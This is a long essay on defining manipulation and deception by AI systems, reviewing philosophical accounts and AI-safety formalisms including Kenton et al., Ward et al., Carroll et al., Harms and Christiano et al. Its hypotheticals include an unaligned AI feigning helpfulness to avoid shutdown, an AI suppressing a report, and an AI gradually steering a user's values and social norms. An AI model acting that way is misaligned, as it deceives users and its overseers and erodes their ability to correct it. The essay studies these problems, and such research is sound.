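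People who hold this view disagree about whose standards count. Noggle's 1996 version uses the manipulator's own standards, and *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) classes it as "influencer-centered". A thatcher who sincerely believes that thatch is harmless does not manipulate the neighbour by saying so under Noggle's version, but does under an objective standard. Noggle's version seems right here, because an honest mistake is not manipulation, but nobody can apply it without knowing what the speaker believes. It also makes the physics teacher a manipulator, because the teacher knows that the Bohr model is false. One could reply that the ideal for a beginner's belief is lower than truth, but one would then have to specify how much lower.

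Another account treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the patient takes it without being convinced. The account fits nagging and blackmail well, but it doesn't cover Shakespeare's Iago, who ruins Othello mainly by making him suspicious. Most supporters of the account claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation.

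Joel Rudinow combined the two ideas in 1978, proposing that manipulators either deceive people or play on their supposed weaknesses. This definition covers more cases but doesn't explain why they belong together. Noggle's newer account (2025) is that manipulation works by inducing mistakes. Trickery produces a faulty belief or emotion, while pressure makes people act against their own better judgement. The claim about pressure is doubtful, because the doctor's patient may sensibly decide that keeping the doctor's goodwill is worth taking a pill, in which case giving in is no mistake. Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks that no set of necessary and sufficient conditions will work, and that influence is more or less manipulative depending on how closely it resembles the clearest cases.

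### Definitions that leave out intent

Many of these accounts assume that the manipulator is trying to do something. This is contentious even when the manipulator is a person. Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her and makes them feel guilty without consciously intending to. The assumption is even harder to apply to software. An algorithm might try thousands of versions of a web page, keep the ones that hold people's attention, and end up with designs that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that one could infer an AI's intention from its designers' aims, the product's purpose, the user's aims or the effects that somebody should have foreseen, but these can easily conflict.

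Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, avoid the question by leaving intent out. They adapt a definition that biologists use for animal signals. An AI deceives a person if:

- The person registers something, Y, from the AI. Y may be the withholding of a signal.
- The person responds in a way that benefits the AI and would be appropriate if Y meant X.
- X is false.

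"Benefits" can mean that the AI gets a higher reward in training, or that the response serves a goal that researchers infer from the AI's behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the harbour assistant earns a mooring fee when the sailor stays ashore, and it tells the sailor about the barometer but nothing about a ship. Staying ashore benefits the assistant and would be appropriate if there were no other report. Because there is another report, this is deception, whatever the assistant intended.

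The definition also covers a helpful lie, such as telling the sailor that the harbour master has closed the harbour, if the assistant is rewarded for keeping the sailor safe. Kenton and colleagues want it to cover white lies because people should be able to rely on what an AI tells them, even when a lie would help them.

The benefit condition is meant to separate deception from error, but it does this only when the error gains the AI nothing. Suppose a faulty instrument leads an assistant to warn a sailor of a storm. The sailor stays ashore and rates the warning highly, which raises the assistant's reward. The assistant's honest mistake then meets all three conditions for deception.

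Their definition of manipulation combines the philosophical accounts. An AI manipulates a person who registers something from it and responds in a way that benefits it, if the response results from at least one of these causes:

- The AI's message has bypassed the person's rational deliberation.
- The person has adopted a faulty mental state.
- The person is under pressure, because the AI imposes a cost for not doing what it says.

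Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad. It includes pictures of the dangers of smoking, stories that play on the emotions, and jokes that briefly make the listener believe something false. They suggest that some entertainment might not count if the AI makes clear that it is trying to entertain. They accept the remaining false alarms because they would rather flag a harmless case than miss a dangerous one.

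These definitions are sensible for a safety team looking for problems, but they do not help to identify explanations. Under them, an AI tutor that teaches the Bohr model and is rewarded for its pupils' exam answers deceives and manipulates those pupils, because they respond as if the model were true when it is not.

### A game in which the AI hides what it is

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define an incentive to deceive mathematically, also without mentioning intentions or beliefs. Their definitions apply to games in equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against the other players' strategies. For a speaker, a listener and a fact V:

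- **Incentive to influence.** The speaker has some worse strategy that would have changed the listener's decision, whichever best response the listener made to it.
- **Incentive to signal V.** The speaker has an incentive to influence the listener's decision, but would have none if the listener could observe V.
- **Incentive to deceive about V.** The speaker has an incentive to signal V, and the listener decides differently from how they would if they observed V.

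In their main example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned with human preferences (V = 1) or unaligned (V = −1). It knows which, but the human doesn't. The AI helps (H = 1) or refuses (H = −1), and then the human leaves it running (K = 1) or shuts it down (K = −1). The payoffs are:

AI: V × H + 10 × K

H: V × K

Suppose the human shuts down any AI that refuses to help. An unaligned AI dislikes helping, but it gets −1 + 10 = 9 if it helps and 1 − 10 = −9 if it refuses, so it helps, as an aligned AI does. The human sees the same behaviour from both and leaves every AI running, for an average payoff of 0. If the human could observe V, they would shut down unaligned AIs and get 1 every time.

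If unaligned AIs refused to help, they would do worse, and the human would shut them down. The AI therefore has an incentive to influence the human's decision. That incentive disappears if the human can observe V, because the AI's actions then can't affect the decision. The human also leaves AIs running that they would shut down if they knew the AIs were unaligned, so the AI has an incentive to deceive.

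The human has no false beliefs in this game. In equilibrium they respond correctly to the AI's strategy, so they still assign alignment the correct probability of one half. The definition covers missing information that would have changed a decision, whereas deception in the ordinary sense requires a false belief.

In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, an AI knows whether a diamond is still in a vault. It gets a reward of 1 for reporting the diamond's location in coordinates too precise for anyone to understand, and nothing for stating it plainly. It chooses the coordinates, so the human learns nothing. Under the definition, this AI has an incentive to deceive, although it gains nothing from the human's ignorance. An expert who explains badly can count as a deceiver in the same way. Ward and colleagues describe the AI's deception as a side effect and suggest that future definitions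 could separate it from intentional deception.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) bring intent back as one of four criteria that a definition of manipulation might use. They review ways to measure each criterion and find problems with all of them.

| Criterion | Meaning | Possible measurement | Main difficulty |
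|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing the person raises the system's reward in training | Look for a path in a causal diagram from the system's action through the person's state to its reward | It is often unclear which variables and arrows to draw |
| Intent | The system seems to plan how its behaviour will affect some objective | Change what its actions do, and see whether it adapts to keep its influence | Researchers disagree about what counts as planning |
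| Covertness | The person does not know how the system is trying to change them | Ask people, or test how well they understand the system | People can be wrong, and the question itself may suggest an answer |
| Harm | The influence leaves the person worse off | Estimate how the person would have changed without the system | Someone has to judge which changes are bad |

A system may never have learnt to act on an incentive to manipulate, so the incentive does not prove that manipulation is happening. Manipulation can also occur without an incentive. For example, a language model might imitate manipulative characters from novels in its training data, even if it was never rewarded for influencing anybody.

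Carroll and colleagues cite several formal proposals for defining intent. In Hal Ashton's simplest version, a system intends a result if it had other options, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Checking this requires knowing what the system predicts and values, which is hard to learn from a language model. But a definition of manipulation without intent would also include accidents. For example, a recommender system that tries out posts at random in training might once show a harmful one that happens to raise its reward, and calling that manipulation seems wrong.

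Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because people who know about an influence are persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, who apply the same criteria to European law in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), treat covertness only as a useful proxy, because it misses guilt trips. This seems right, since someone who gives in to an obvious guilt trip has not freely agreed but could have refused.

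### A teacher who plans a lesson

Suppose a student on a sailing course thinks that a falling barometer reading causes storms. The teacher could tell him this is wrong, but she expects he would nod and forget it. So on a clear morning she asks him to push the barometer's needle down by hand and predict the afternoon's weather. He predicts a storm. The afternoon stays fine, and she explains air pressure.

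The teacher meets all of Ashton's conditions for intending to change her student's belief. She had other options, she can observe whether he changes his mind, she foresees that the demonstration will change it, and the school rewards her when he passes the exam. That reward also gives her an incentive. The lesson is covert too, because she hides its purpose until the afternoon so that the result will surprise him. If an AI tutor gave the lesson and deducted marks for wrong answers, it might also pressure the student in Kenton and colleagues' sense.

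Like the teacher, the thatcher who blames a fire on the drought so that the neighbour will keep her roof has an incentive, plans what to say, and conceals his purpose. Harm is the only one of Carroll and colleagues' four criteria that separates him from the teacher, and it depends on what is good for the listener.

Defining manipulation by a more specific intention might work better. Carroll and colleagues report broad agreement that deception involves intending to cause a belief that the speaker thinks is false. The sailing teacher has no such intention. However, the teacher who presents the Bohr model does, and a thatcher who charms the neighbour into loving her roof may not.

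The same aim can lead a speaker to inform in one situation and conceal in another. In a third example from Ward and colleagues, an AI wants to prevent a nuclear launch. It can deliver or suppress an intelligence report that it has not read, and the human wants to launch only if the report says that an attack is coming. If the probability that the report says this is 0.7, the human will launch without the report, so the AI delivers it and reduces the chance of a launch from 1 to 0.7. If the probability is 0.3, the human will not launch without the report, and delivering it would raise the chance from 0 to 0.3, so the AI suppresses it. The AI has an incentive to deceive only in the second case.

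According to Michael Klenk, a manipulator chooses a method without regard to whether it reveals reasons for the target to think or act as the manipulator wants. Claudia Mills similarly argues that manipulators choose reasons for their effect and will use a bad one if it works. The needle demonstration changes the student's mind because it is good evidence against his theory. If it were a conjuring trick that proved nothing, a conscientious teacher would not use it, however convincing it was.

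This gives the right answer for the lesson, and it suggests an experiment. Researchers could offer an AI an argument that is persuasive but worthless as evidence, in a situation where the AI benefits from persuading, and see whether it uses the argument. The weak point is that a speaker can still select which reasons to reveal. The falling barometer is a reason to stay ashore, so an assistant that mentions only the barometer reveals a genuine reason while hiding a better one. Requiring the speaker to reveal every reason that matters would rule this out, but we would again have to decide which omissions matter.

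### Speakers that ignore what the listener concludes

If the problem is that the speaker chooses words for their effect on the listener, one remedy is a speaker that provides relevant information and has no preference about what the listener ends up believing or wanting.

Designers could attempt this by changing the system's objective. A speaker that maximises expected utility scores each message m by adding up P(a | m) × U(a) over the listener's possible actions a. The remedy replaces P(a | m) with a fixed probability P₀(a), which is the same for every message:

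Score(m) = Σ P₀(a) × U(a)

Suppose the harbour assistant gets a reward of 1 if the boat stays in the harbour. With the ordinary objective, it scores 1 if it mentions only the barometer, because the sailor will stay, and 0 if it also mentions the ship. If the assistant instead assumes that the sailor stays half the time whatever it says, both messages score 0.5, so it gains nothing by hiding the ship.

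Carroll and colleagues call this hiding an incentive, because the sailor still responds to what the assistant says but the assistant optimises as if the sailor did not. They cite work by Farquhar and colleagues on protecting a "delicate state", the parts of a person, such as beliefs or moods, that a system should have no incentive to change. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, 2023) describes a related method, which removes the paths in a game that reward deception. This method stopped an agent from deceiving in two simple games, which have far fewer paths than a conversation. Shielding, another family of safety methods, also stopped the deception and tended to leave the agent with more reward.

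Removing the assistant's incentive to mislead does not give it a reason to inform, because both of its messages score 0.5 and so does saying nothing. The designers have to add something that favours good messages, such as points for true, relevant statements and a penalty for length. These additions depend only on the message, so an assistant that optimises them will not notice that the sailor has misunderstood.

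Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system that chooses the order of maths exercises. Its purpose is to change what students believe, so it would be useless if it ignored its effect on them. Designers might therefore let it influence beliefs but not desires. But learning facts also changes what people want, and Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI's own model of a person may not clearly separate beliefs from desires.

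In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes likes a lot about the indifferent speaker but rejects it because he believes explaining unintuitive things requires caring whether the listener understands. He thinks the most important use of advanced AI is to discover important truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. For this he wants something like a "disagreeable nerd" who keeps looking for better ways to set people straight.

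The formal accounts of explanation support him. Harding and colleagues' speaker, the robot in model reconciliation and the speaker in Armstrong's exam all choose words for their effect on the listener. A completely indifferent speaker could match them only by luck. The sailing teacher, if indifferent, would have stated the correct theory once and moved on.

A commenter on Byrnes's post proposes a compromise in which the AI should not optimise for influencing people's beliefs "except in certain permitted (often myopic) ways". Myopic here means considering the immediate effect of its words and ignoring later consequences. For example, an AI might help people at its developer write a model spec, the document that sets out how the developer's models should behave. It could try hard to make them understand the relevant considerations, but without regard to what they then write. If it worried that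 the default interpretation would lead to a worse document, it should say so openly in a note rather than frame the discussion to get a different result.

A myopic harbour assistant would choose the message that makes the sailor's forecast as accurate as possible, ignoring whether the boat goes out. It would mention the ship, because the sailor's forecast would be wrong otherwise. It could also notice that the sailor had misunderstood and try again. This answers much of Byrnes's objection, since the assistant tries to improve the sailor's understanding without regard to mooring fees.

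However, an assistant that ignores the listener's decisions can leave the listener worse off. Suppose the gambler with two slot machines asks only about the blue one. A myopic assistant corrects the gambler's estimate of the blue machine, and the gambler switches to the red one, which is worse. The assistant has not manipulated the gambler, but a friend who considered what the gambler would do next would have mentioned the red machine too.

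The commenter concedes that myopic help will sometimes be of lower quality, but thinks it can still do a great deal of good when people have asked the question. The commenter also shares Byrnes's worry that an AI's other goals could erode such guidelines.

The harder choice is how far ahead an explainer may plan. Carroll and colleagues point out that longer planning gives a system more opportunities to manipulate, since a recommender cannot make somebody addicted in one step but might over many. A tutor that plans over a months-long course in quantum mechanics can introduce an idea in March because the student will need it in June, but it also has time to change what the student enjoys and whom the student trusts. A tutor that plans only one answer at a time cannot deliberately do either.

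## Whether the distinction depends on the listener's values

Anyone who calls some changes in a student's wishes education and others manipulation seems to rely on a view about which changes are good. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2019 that nobody can avoid this. He thought explanation could be defined, but he was not confident that explanation without manipulation could be.

Teachers and manipulators simplify, omit and emphasise in the same ways, so Armstrong thought the only difference left was whether the listener ends up with a better understanding. Telling them apart therefore requires a measure of understanding. A listener cannot learn everything, so the measure has to give some facts more weight than others. For a sailor, one report from a weather ship matters more than a thousand readings from Antarctica, but only because the sailor wants a pleasant afternoon at sea and a safe return.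 Designers who reward an AI for scoring well on this measure are rewarding it for producing a chosen state in somebody's mind. Armstrong found this awkward because people usually judge manipulation by its means, while this reward depends only on the result.

### Teachers, truth and syllabuses

A commenter on Armstrong's post asked whether, by this standard, every teacher who wants a class to understand something is a manipulator, and added that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and that people have to use some of their own values to decide who is right. The commenter was not persuaded, arguing that truth does not depend on what anyone wants, so there might be a way to share truths that does not depend on it either.

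Others replied that a person's selection of truths does depend on values, even if the truths do not. A mind can hold only some of them, and a simplified picture is accurate about some things at the expense of others. Armstrong added that beliefs and values are hard to separate in practice. As people understand more, they tend to become more individualist and less respectful of traditional practices and group identities. He mostly welcomes these changes but accepts that people with other values could object.

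Teachers' success is weaker evidence than it looks. A school can mark a physics paper because somebody has already chosen a syllabus, and so decided what is worth knowing.

A speaker can also change a listener's values by explaining the listener to herself. Another commenter imagined a mind made of several parts with different wants, and an AI that explains to one part how the others work, or just draws attention to some of them. If an AI correctly tells the neighbour that she loves her thatched roof mainly because it impresses visitors, she might stop loving it. Even asking what her late father would have thought of a tin roof draws her attention to one part of herself, while the AI appears only to be finding out what she prefers. The commenter thought this kind of influence was harder to deal with than false beliefs, which a test of her predictions might reveal. He considered the general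 problem unsolvable, but suggested starting with a rough model of what the listener approves of and using it to limit what the AI may explain or ask. Armstrong agreed that a definition needs some human values, though not all of them.

Armstrong had reached a similar view about AI systems designed to have little impact on the world. For any action such a system takes, someone can write down a utility function that ranks it as the worst possible. To call the impact low, people have to dismiss some utility functions as unreasonable, and Armstrong thought they need their own values to decide which. A critic replied that a few simple goals unconnected with human values, such as staying switched on or seeing blue pixels, might be enough to measure impact. That could work for impact but offers little help with manipulation, because a speaker can change what a listener cares about without affecting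 any pixels.

As the researcher whose question prompted Armstrong's post replied, this shows only that simple attempts at a definition fail. A definition might still exist, it might be too complicated for anyone to grasp, or the word "manipulation" might cover several conflicting notions.

### Permitting explanation or forbidding manipulation

The commenter who defended teachers thought it more promising to specify what counts as explaining than what counts as manipulating. The reasoning came from computer security, where an administrator can either block a list of programs or allow only the programs on a list. The second is usually safer, because nobody can list every attack in advance.

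Rules for the harbour assistant show the difference. If the harbour forbids the assistant to lie, flatter or withhold reports, the assistant can still put the barometer first or talk until the sailor misses the tide. If the harbour instead lets it only read out every instrument and report in a fixed order, followed by a forecast, that rule prevents both tricks, but it also prevents the assistant from helping a sailor who thinks that falling barometers cause storms.

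A commenter on *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* suggested a more generous permission, under which an AI may try as hard as it likes to make people understand the evidence and arguments it has found, but may not try to make them accept the conclusion. If people fully understood an argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the AI would stop there. This would allow persistent teaching of hard subjects. But the AI would still choose which arguments to find and present, so whoever writes the permission has to say which ones matter.

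Armstrong leaned towards forbidding extreme manipulation. He saw no boundary between explanation and manipulation in general, but he thought the extreme cases differed from explanation, so banning them could help, especially with an AI of limited ability. He also suggested making the AI's values closer to people's, since an AI with nearly the same goals as its listeners has less to gain by changing their minds. Both measures require somebody to say what people value, even though they don't require an exact definition of manipulation.

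### What the listener would have wanted without the AI

An exact definition might still be possible if it compared the listener's values with a baseline instead of judging them good or bad. Suppose a cook asks an AI for an hour's lesson on moral philosophy. The probability the AI assigns to her caring about pigs for their own sake rises from 0.1 before the lesson to 0.6 after it, and she may well take pork off her menu.

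Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, proposed a baseline in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024), as part of an attempt to define corrigibility, the property of letting people correct an AI or switch it off. He compares the person's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing:

manipulation(π) = (1 + max(0, −empowerment(π))) / sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1

Here π is the AI's policy, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and V is the person's values. The function sim measures how similar two probability distributions are, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). Empowerment is the increase in the person's power under π compared with π₀.

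Harms defines a person's power as how much better things turn out, by her own values, because her actions express those values rather than others. His example is a queen who likes pizza best. If her servants bring whatever she orders, she has a lot of power over her dinner. If they ignore her orders and read her preference from her face, she gets pizza every time but has no power, because what she says makes no difference.

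For the cook, take sim to be the overlap between the two distributions, and suppose that the lesson does not reduce her power.

| | Does not care about pigs | Cares about pigs |
|---|---|---|
| If the AI does nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After the lesson | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Overlap (the smaller of the two) | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The overlap is 0.5, so the lesson scores 1 / 0.5 − 1 = 1. A lesson that didn't change her values would score 0. Hypnosis that produced the same change would also score 1. Locking her out of her kitchen would get a positive score without changing her mind about anything, because it would reduce her power.

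When Harms proposed the measure, he acknowledged its main problem, which is that it discourages an AI from helping people to change in ways they would endorse on reflection, even by talking about the history of philosophy. He knew of no better formula and offered this one as a stopgap.

Byrnes thinks the stopgap is worse than Harms admits, because even plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied that he meant only terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. The AI may say that a shop is closed, which changes someone's plan to go there. It should not change how much the person cares about pigs by telling intense stories about their suffering, unless it needs the stories to counteract some other pressure on the person's values. Harms gave the example of driving home through a small town and learning that an accident had closed the road to it, so he took a detour,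 which changed his plan but not how he judged outcomes.

Byrnes then conceded that his criticism might be overstated. He still could not use the idea, because he does not know how to give a brain-like AI a goal that depends on such an abstract distinction.

The distinction between terminal values and plans works well in the road example but is harder to apply to the cook. Suppose the lesson mentions that pigs can suffer as much as dogs, and the cook stops serving pork. If she always cared about any animal that can suffer, she has corrected a belief and changed her plan, but if she cared only about dogs, she has acquired a new terminal value. The AI said the same thing in both cases, and she may be unable to tell which one describes her.

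### Defending the listener against other people

Using inaction as the baseline can also make the formula count protecting someone's values as manipulation. Suppose a meat company's advertising would persuade the cook to stop caring about animals unless the AI intervened. If the AI blocks the advertising at her request, her values end up different from what they would have been if it had done nothing. When a commenter raised this problem, Harms agreed and added that in the extreme case the AI might manipulate people on behalf of whoever would otherwise have influenced them.

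He suggested asking what the person would value if the AI did nothing for just the next minute. A minute's inaction would hardly change her values, so the AI could build her a fortress against propaganda if she asked for one. But the shorter comparison also makes gradual steering look harmless. The cook's change from 0.1 to 0.6, spread evenly over an hour, is less than one percentage point a minute.

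Another commenter proposed comparing a lesson's influence with that of other possible lessons. An AI can carry out the instruction "teach me about philosophy" in many ways, which influence people to different degrees. The commenter suggested that it choose a typical one, without straining to keep the listener's mind unchanged or picking unusually effective framings. Harms liked the idea but worried about a propagandist who rewards AI systems for changing their users' values. An AI permitted a certain amount of influence might use all of it on the propagandist's behalf.

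Harms later withdrew the whole formalism for a different reason. He had defined power as a difference between two outcomes, so an AI can increase it by making the second one worse. He realised that the second outcome is the ordinary one, in which people's actions match their values. An AI that maximised power would therefore have a reason to make the real world worse, because that would increase the difference between it and an imaginary one. The error is in the empowerment term, so it does not affect the comparison of values, but it shows how easily a formula that looks right can reward a disastrous outcome. Harms noted that none of the researchers who had read his work seemed to have noticed the error either.

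### What the listener would want after reflection

A different baseline is what the person would conclude given unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. An AI counsels her if it moves her towards those conclusions and manipulates her if it moves her away from them. The philosophy lesson is then counsel if the cook would eventually have come to care about pigs without the lesson, and manipulation if she would not.

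Byrnes considers the idea worth pursuing but raises several doubts. A person with infinite time might go mad. Reflection might not lead to a single result, and for some people it might not even lead to true beliefs. An AI that acted on the cook's hypothetical conclusions might also refuse to let the actual cook correct it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal of coherent extrapolated volition applies a similar baseline to humanity as a whole. Under this proposal, an AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. A commenter on Byrnes's post accepted that this would separate help from manipulation if the extrapolation had a definite result, but doubted that it does, since people have contradictory desires. Armstrong has criticised this kind of extrapolation for years.

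The baseline would not be a good definition even if it gave a definite result, because it ignores how the AI changes someone. If the cook would have come to care about pigs after years of thought, an AI that hypnotised her into caring about them tonight would count as giving counsel.

People can instead judge the process, using a principle that van Fraassen proposed for a person's attitude to her own future opinions. If A is some claim, the principle is:

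P_now(A | P_later(A) = p) = p

This means that if she learnt what probability she would later give to A, she would adopt it now. A sailor who trusts the barometer follows this principle. If the sailor learns only that looking at the barometer will raise their probability of a storm to 0.67, that is already a good reason to adopt 0.67. Nobody should place the same trust in opinions they will hold when drunk, or after somebody has deceived them about their own sanity.

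A commenter on Byrnes's post applies this to desires and calls a change legitimate if the person would trust it in advance. Many people refuse to try heroin, although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they do not regard that change in their desires as legitimate. They might avoid a manipulative AI for the same reason. The commenter suggests using data on how people's opinions shift over time to train a fast AI to predict what they would conclude through a slower process they trust.

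This allows the philosophy lesson and rules out hypnosis, as long as the cook trusts the lesson and not the hypnosis. But she knows only that she is about to have a philosophy lesson, not which of a thousand possible lessons the AI has picked or why. The commenter also expects that what makes a change legitimate is as complicated as human values, which supports Armstrong.

### An average over possible future selves

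Christiano and colleagues tried to avoid judging the process. An appendix to their report on eliciting latent knowledge supposes that an AI can honestly answer simple questions about what would happen, such as whether someone will be safe and fed tomorrow. A person uses the answers to choose which possible version of herself from tomorrow to trust with further decisions. That version chooses another, and after a long chain of such choices, the last version judges whether the AI's action was good. The AI does not need to predict all these judgements in detail, and in the meantime it should mostly keep people safe and keep their options open.

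A clever manipulator could corrupt the chain. In the appendix's example, someone watches a ten-second advert designed by a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain more paperclips. Five years later, the viewer decides paperclips are wonderful and devotes their life to making them. Nothing along the way looks wrong, so asking about safety or food would not reveal the problem.

Christiano and colleagues rely on the manipulation being rare, not on detecting it, since it happens only when somebody selects an action very carefully. Before watching, the viewer had no strong preference between this advert and many others. Nearly all the possible future selves who saw a different advert think a world full of paperclips would be bad. An AI that averages over these possible selves would not choose the paperclip advert, even if nobody ever found out how it worked.

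The same reasoning separates two lessons that the other baselines treat alike. Suppose both change the cook's values from 0.1 to 0.6. The ordinary lesson is one of a hundred that would have looked equally good to her beforehand, and most of them would have had a similar effect. The hand-picked lesson also comes from a hundred that would have looked equally good to her, but it is the only one of them that would have changed her mind.

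| Baseline | Ordinary lesson | Hand-picked lesson |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does nothing | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Reflection, if she would come to care about pigs | Counsel | Counsel |
| Reflection, if she would not | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Average over comparable lessons | Allowed | Ruled out |

These are probably the verdicts most people would give if the hand-picked lesson worked through clever framing. But the lesson might instead contain a brilliant argument that only the AI has discovered, and the average would rule that out too. Christiano and colleagues describe a similar counterexample, in which people stay sane only in air of a particular composition and slowly go mad in any other. An AI that averaged over many possible atmospheres would conclude that madness was the right result of reflection. They suggest treating the average as a default, which an AI could set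 aside for conditions like those that people are adapted to. They reject using whatever would happen if nobody asked the AI as the default, because other manipulators may have shaped that. Harms's baseline fails for this reason when advertisers are active.

The average also depends on how much weight each future gets, and the facts about the cook don't determine those weights. A commenter on Byrnes's post works through a case about how much someone values cats and dogs, and the same reasoning applies to pigs. Suppose one film would make the cook care about pigs and nothing would have the opposite effect. If the futures with and without the film count equally, the average falls halfway between her current values and caring about pigs. If the film is difficult to make, few futures contain it, and the average stays close to her current values. If the AI would have to go to great lengths to keep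 the film from her, she sees it in most futures, and the average is much closer to caring about pigs.

To defend her against a human or artificial propagandist, the AI has to consider what the propagandist might have done instead, and Christiano and colleagues are unsure whether anyone can extract that information from an AI. They also worry that an AI could find it easier to satisfy people than to serve them well. They propose having people in one possible future judge a different one, so that the AI gains nothing by making a future's inhabitants easy to please. They call the scheme their best guess and say it needs much more work.

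### Byrnes's argument about free will

Byrnes suspects that no baseline will yield a precise definition, because he thinks the everyday concept of manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of free will. People attribute wants to a thing when they can predict the results of its movements but not the movements themselves. For example, somebody watching a man drink coffee can foresee that he will get his coffee, but not each movement of his hand. The observer then treats the man's want as a cause that has no cause of its own.

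On this account, people who are deciding whether someone was manipulated trace that person's action back to a will and stop there. If Bob deceives Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, they trace the press through Ahmed to Bob. If Ahmed knew what the button did, they stop at Ahmed. But Ahmed's wants have causes too, such as the hormone that an empty stomach releases. Byrnes thinks a choice feels less free the better an observer can predict it from its causes, so the concept suits observers who predict people badly.

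An AI that predicted people very well would find little use for the distinction between explanation and manipulation. Suppose it is teaching a cook ethics and knows that she will come to care about pigs if the lesson begins with the utilitarians, but not if it begins with Kant. The AI has to begin somewhere, so its choice determines what she will value, and neither result is the one she would have reached of her own free will. Byrnes expects such an AI to see people much as programmers see software, as systems that respond to whatever anyone does to them.

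He fears that a wish not to manipulate would then do little to restrain the AI. People who become good at influencing others mostly use the skill and call it inspiration or leadership, and they buy books such as *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI that wanted to respect social norms but also wanted a particular future might gradually shift the norms towards that future and regard each step as helpful advice.

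Although a concept with a mistaken origin can still be useful, Byrnes expects a capable AI to plan with an accurate model of people, in which the concept of manipulation plays no part. He compares this to planning lunar trajectories for NASA. The moon may seem to follow the planner on a walk at night, but the planner would use physics and ignore the illusion.

He also considers a definition of agency that explicitly depends on the observer. Something is an agent to an observer who can predict its ends but not its means. Temperature similarly matters only to observers who cannot track every particle, yet physicists define it precisely. This definition of agency might work, but it can't be used to detect manipulation. Someone brainwashed into wanting paperclips who then makes them by ingenious methods still counts as an agent.

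Byrnes presents all this as his current guess. In reply to a commenter, he agreed that an intuitive concept can be incoherent while a similar, well-defined one captures much of what people meant by it. In control theory, for example, a system controls for something if it pushes an error signal towards zero. This definition covers much of what people mean by wanting and doesn't involve free will. It remains an open question whether manipulation has a similar replacement.

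### Definitions without free will

One candidate definition, which uses only beliefs and preferences, says that an AI manipulates a person if it tells falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give the person false beliefs, and the person acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the AI's preferences. The commenter who proposed it took it as proof that the concept of manipulation does not need free will. The definition also still works when the AI gets better at predicting people, because an AI that knows exactly what the sailor will do can also know that the sailor's forecast is wrong.

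Byrnes answered that individual examples may not mention free will, but that a lifetime of thinking in those terms affects how people understand the word. The more serious weakness is that the definition covers the assistant that hides the ship's report but misses the thatcher who charms the neighbour into loving her roof, because the neighbour need not believe anything false. Another commenter fixed this by counting influence as manipulation if it puts a person's views at odds with either the world or the person's own core values. The second condition covers the thatcher, but only by bringing back the question of which values are really the neighbour's.

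A third suggestion is to judge persuasion by its effect on reproductive success. Persuasion is counsel if it increases the listener's reproductive success, and manipulation if it reduces the listener's and increases the speaker's. This standard doesn't depend on what anyone wants, but few people would accept it. A doctor who profits by recommending contraception to a patient who wants no children would count as a manipulator.

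John Wentworth offers an indirect reason to think that a precise distinction between explanation and manipulation exists. A general intelligence solves large problems by splitting them into smaller ones. For example, one part of it might work on how to dry a sweater in ten minutes while another works on how to look nice this evening. The first part could dry the sweater faster if it took over the second part's attention, but if the parts did this all the time, the system would never finish anything complicated. Capable minds must therefore have some way for their parts to work together without overwriting one another's goals. Wentworth guesses that there is one natural way to do this, though he admits that his argument does not identify it.

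Byrnes replied that human thought does not have separate parts of this kind. Someone drying a sweater keeps the evening in mind throughout, much as someone looking at one corner of a painting stays aware of the rest. Wentworth pointed out that people often lose sight of the larger goal, and Byrnes answered that they notice the failure later and learn from it. Another commenter thought that even if people work on one problem at a time, it still needs explaining why only some ways of influencing a later self seem acceptable. Somebody who needs to buy food may tie a string round a finger as a reminder, but does not consider vomiting in order to be hungrier at the shop.

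If Wentworth is right, engineers might one day find the rule by studying capable minds, but it may not transfer to conversations between an AI and a person. The parts of a mind serve a common goal, so an outsider could in principle check whether one part's interference helped or harmed that goal. The cook and the AI have no such common goal. Discussing a related proposal, Byrnes observes that an AI that wants paperclips can easily tell whether someone has tampered with its goal, whereas people are still working out what they want in the long run.

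### Leaving the line to human judgement

In a last reply to Byrnes, a commenter accepts that there is no sharp line between explanation and manipulation and leaves people to draw one. The commenter would have the user tell an obedient AI not to do anything the user would consider manipulative, and to report doubtful cases. The commenter expects this to lead to a future that people like very much, even if it is not exactly their first choice.

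In the thread's running example, the AI has a slight preference for a world full of pink ponies. When the user asks about manipulation, the AI admits that it keeps describing futures in ways that make ponies sound appealing. The user can accept this or tell it to stop.

A sceptic replied that the AI could influence whether the user ever asks, or arrange for somebody less careful to ask instead. A reader can see that the user is being led, but the user, after many conversations with the AI, may not object to any of them. The first commenter answered that an AI that truly wants to follow the instruction would use all its intelligence to follow it rather than get round it. That seems right, but it assumes that the AI's wish to obey is stronger than its other wishes, and nobody yet knows how to ensure that.

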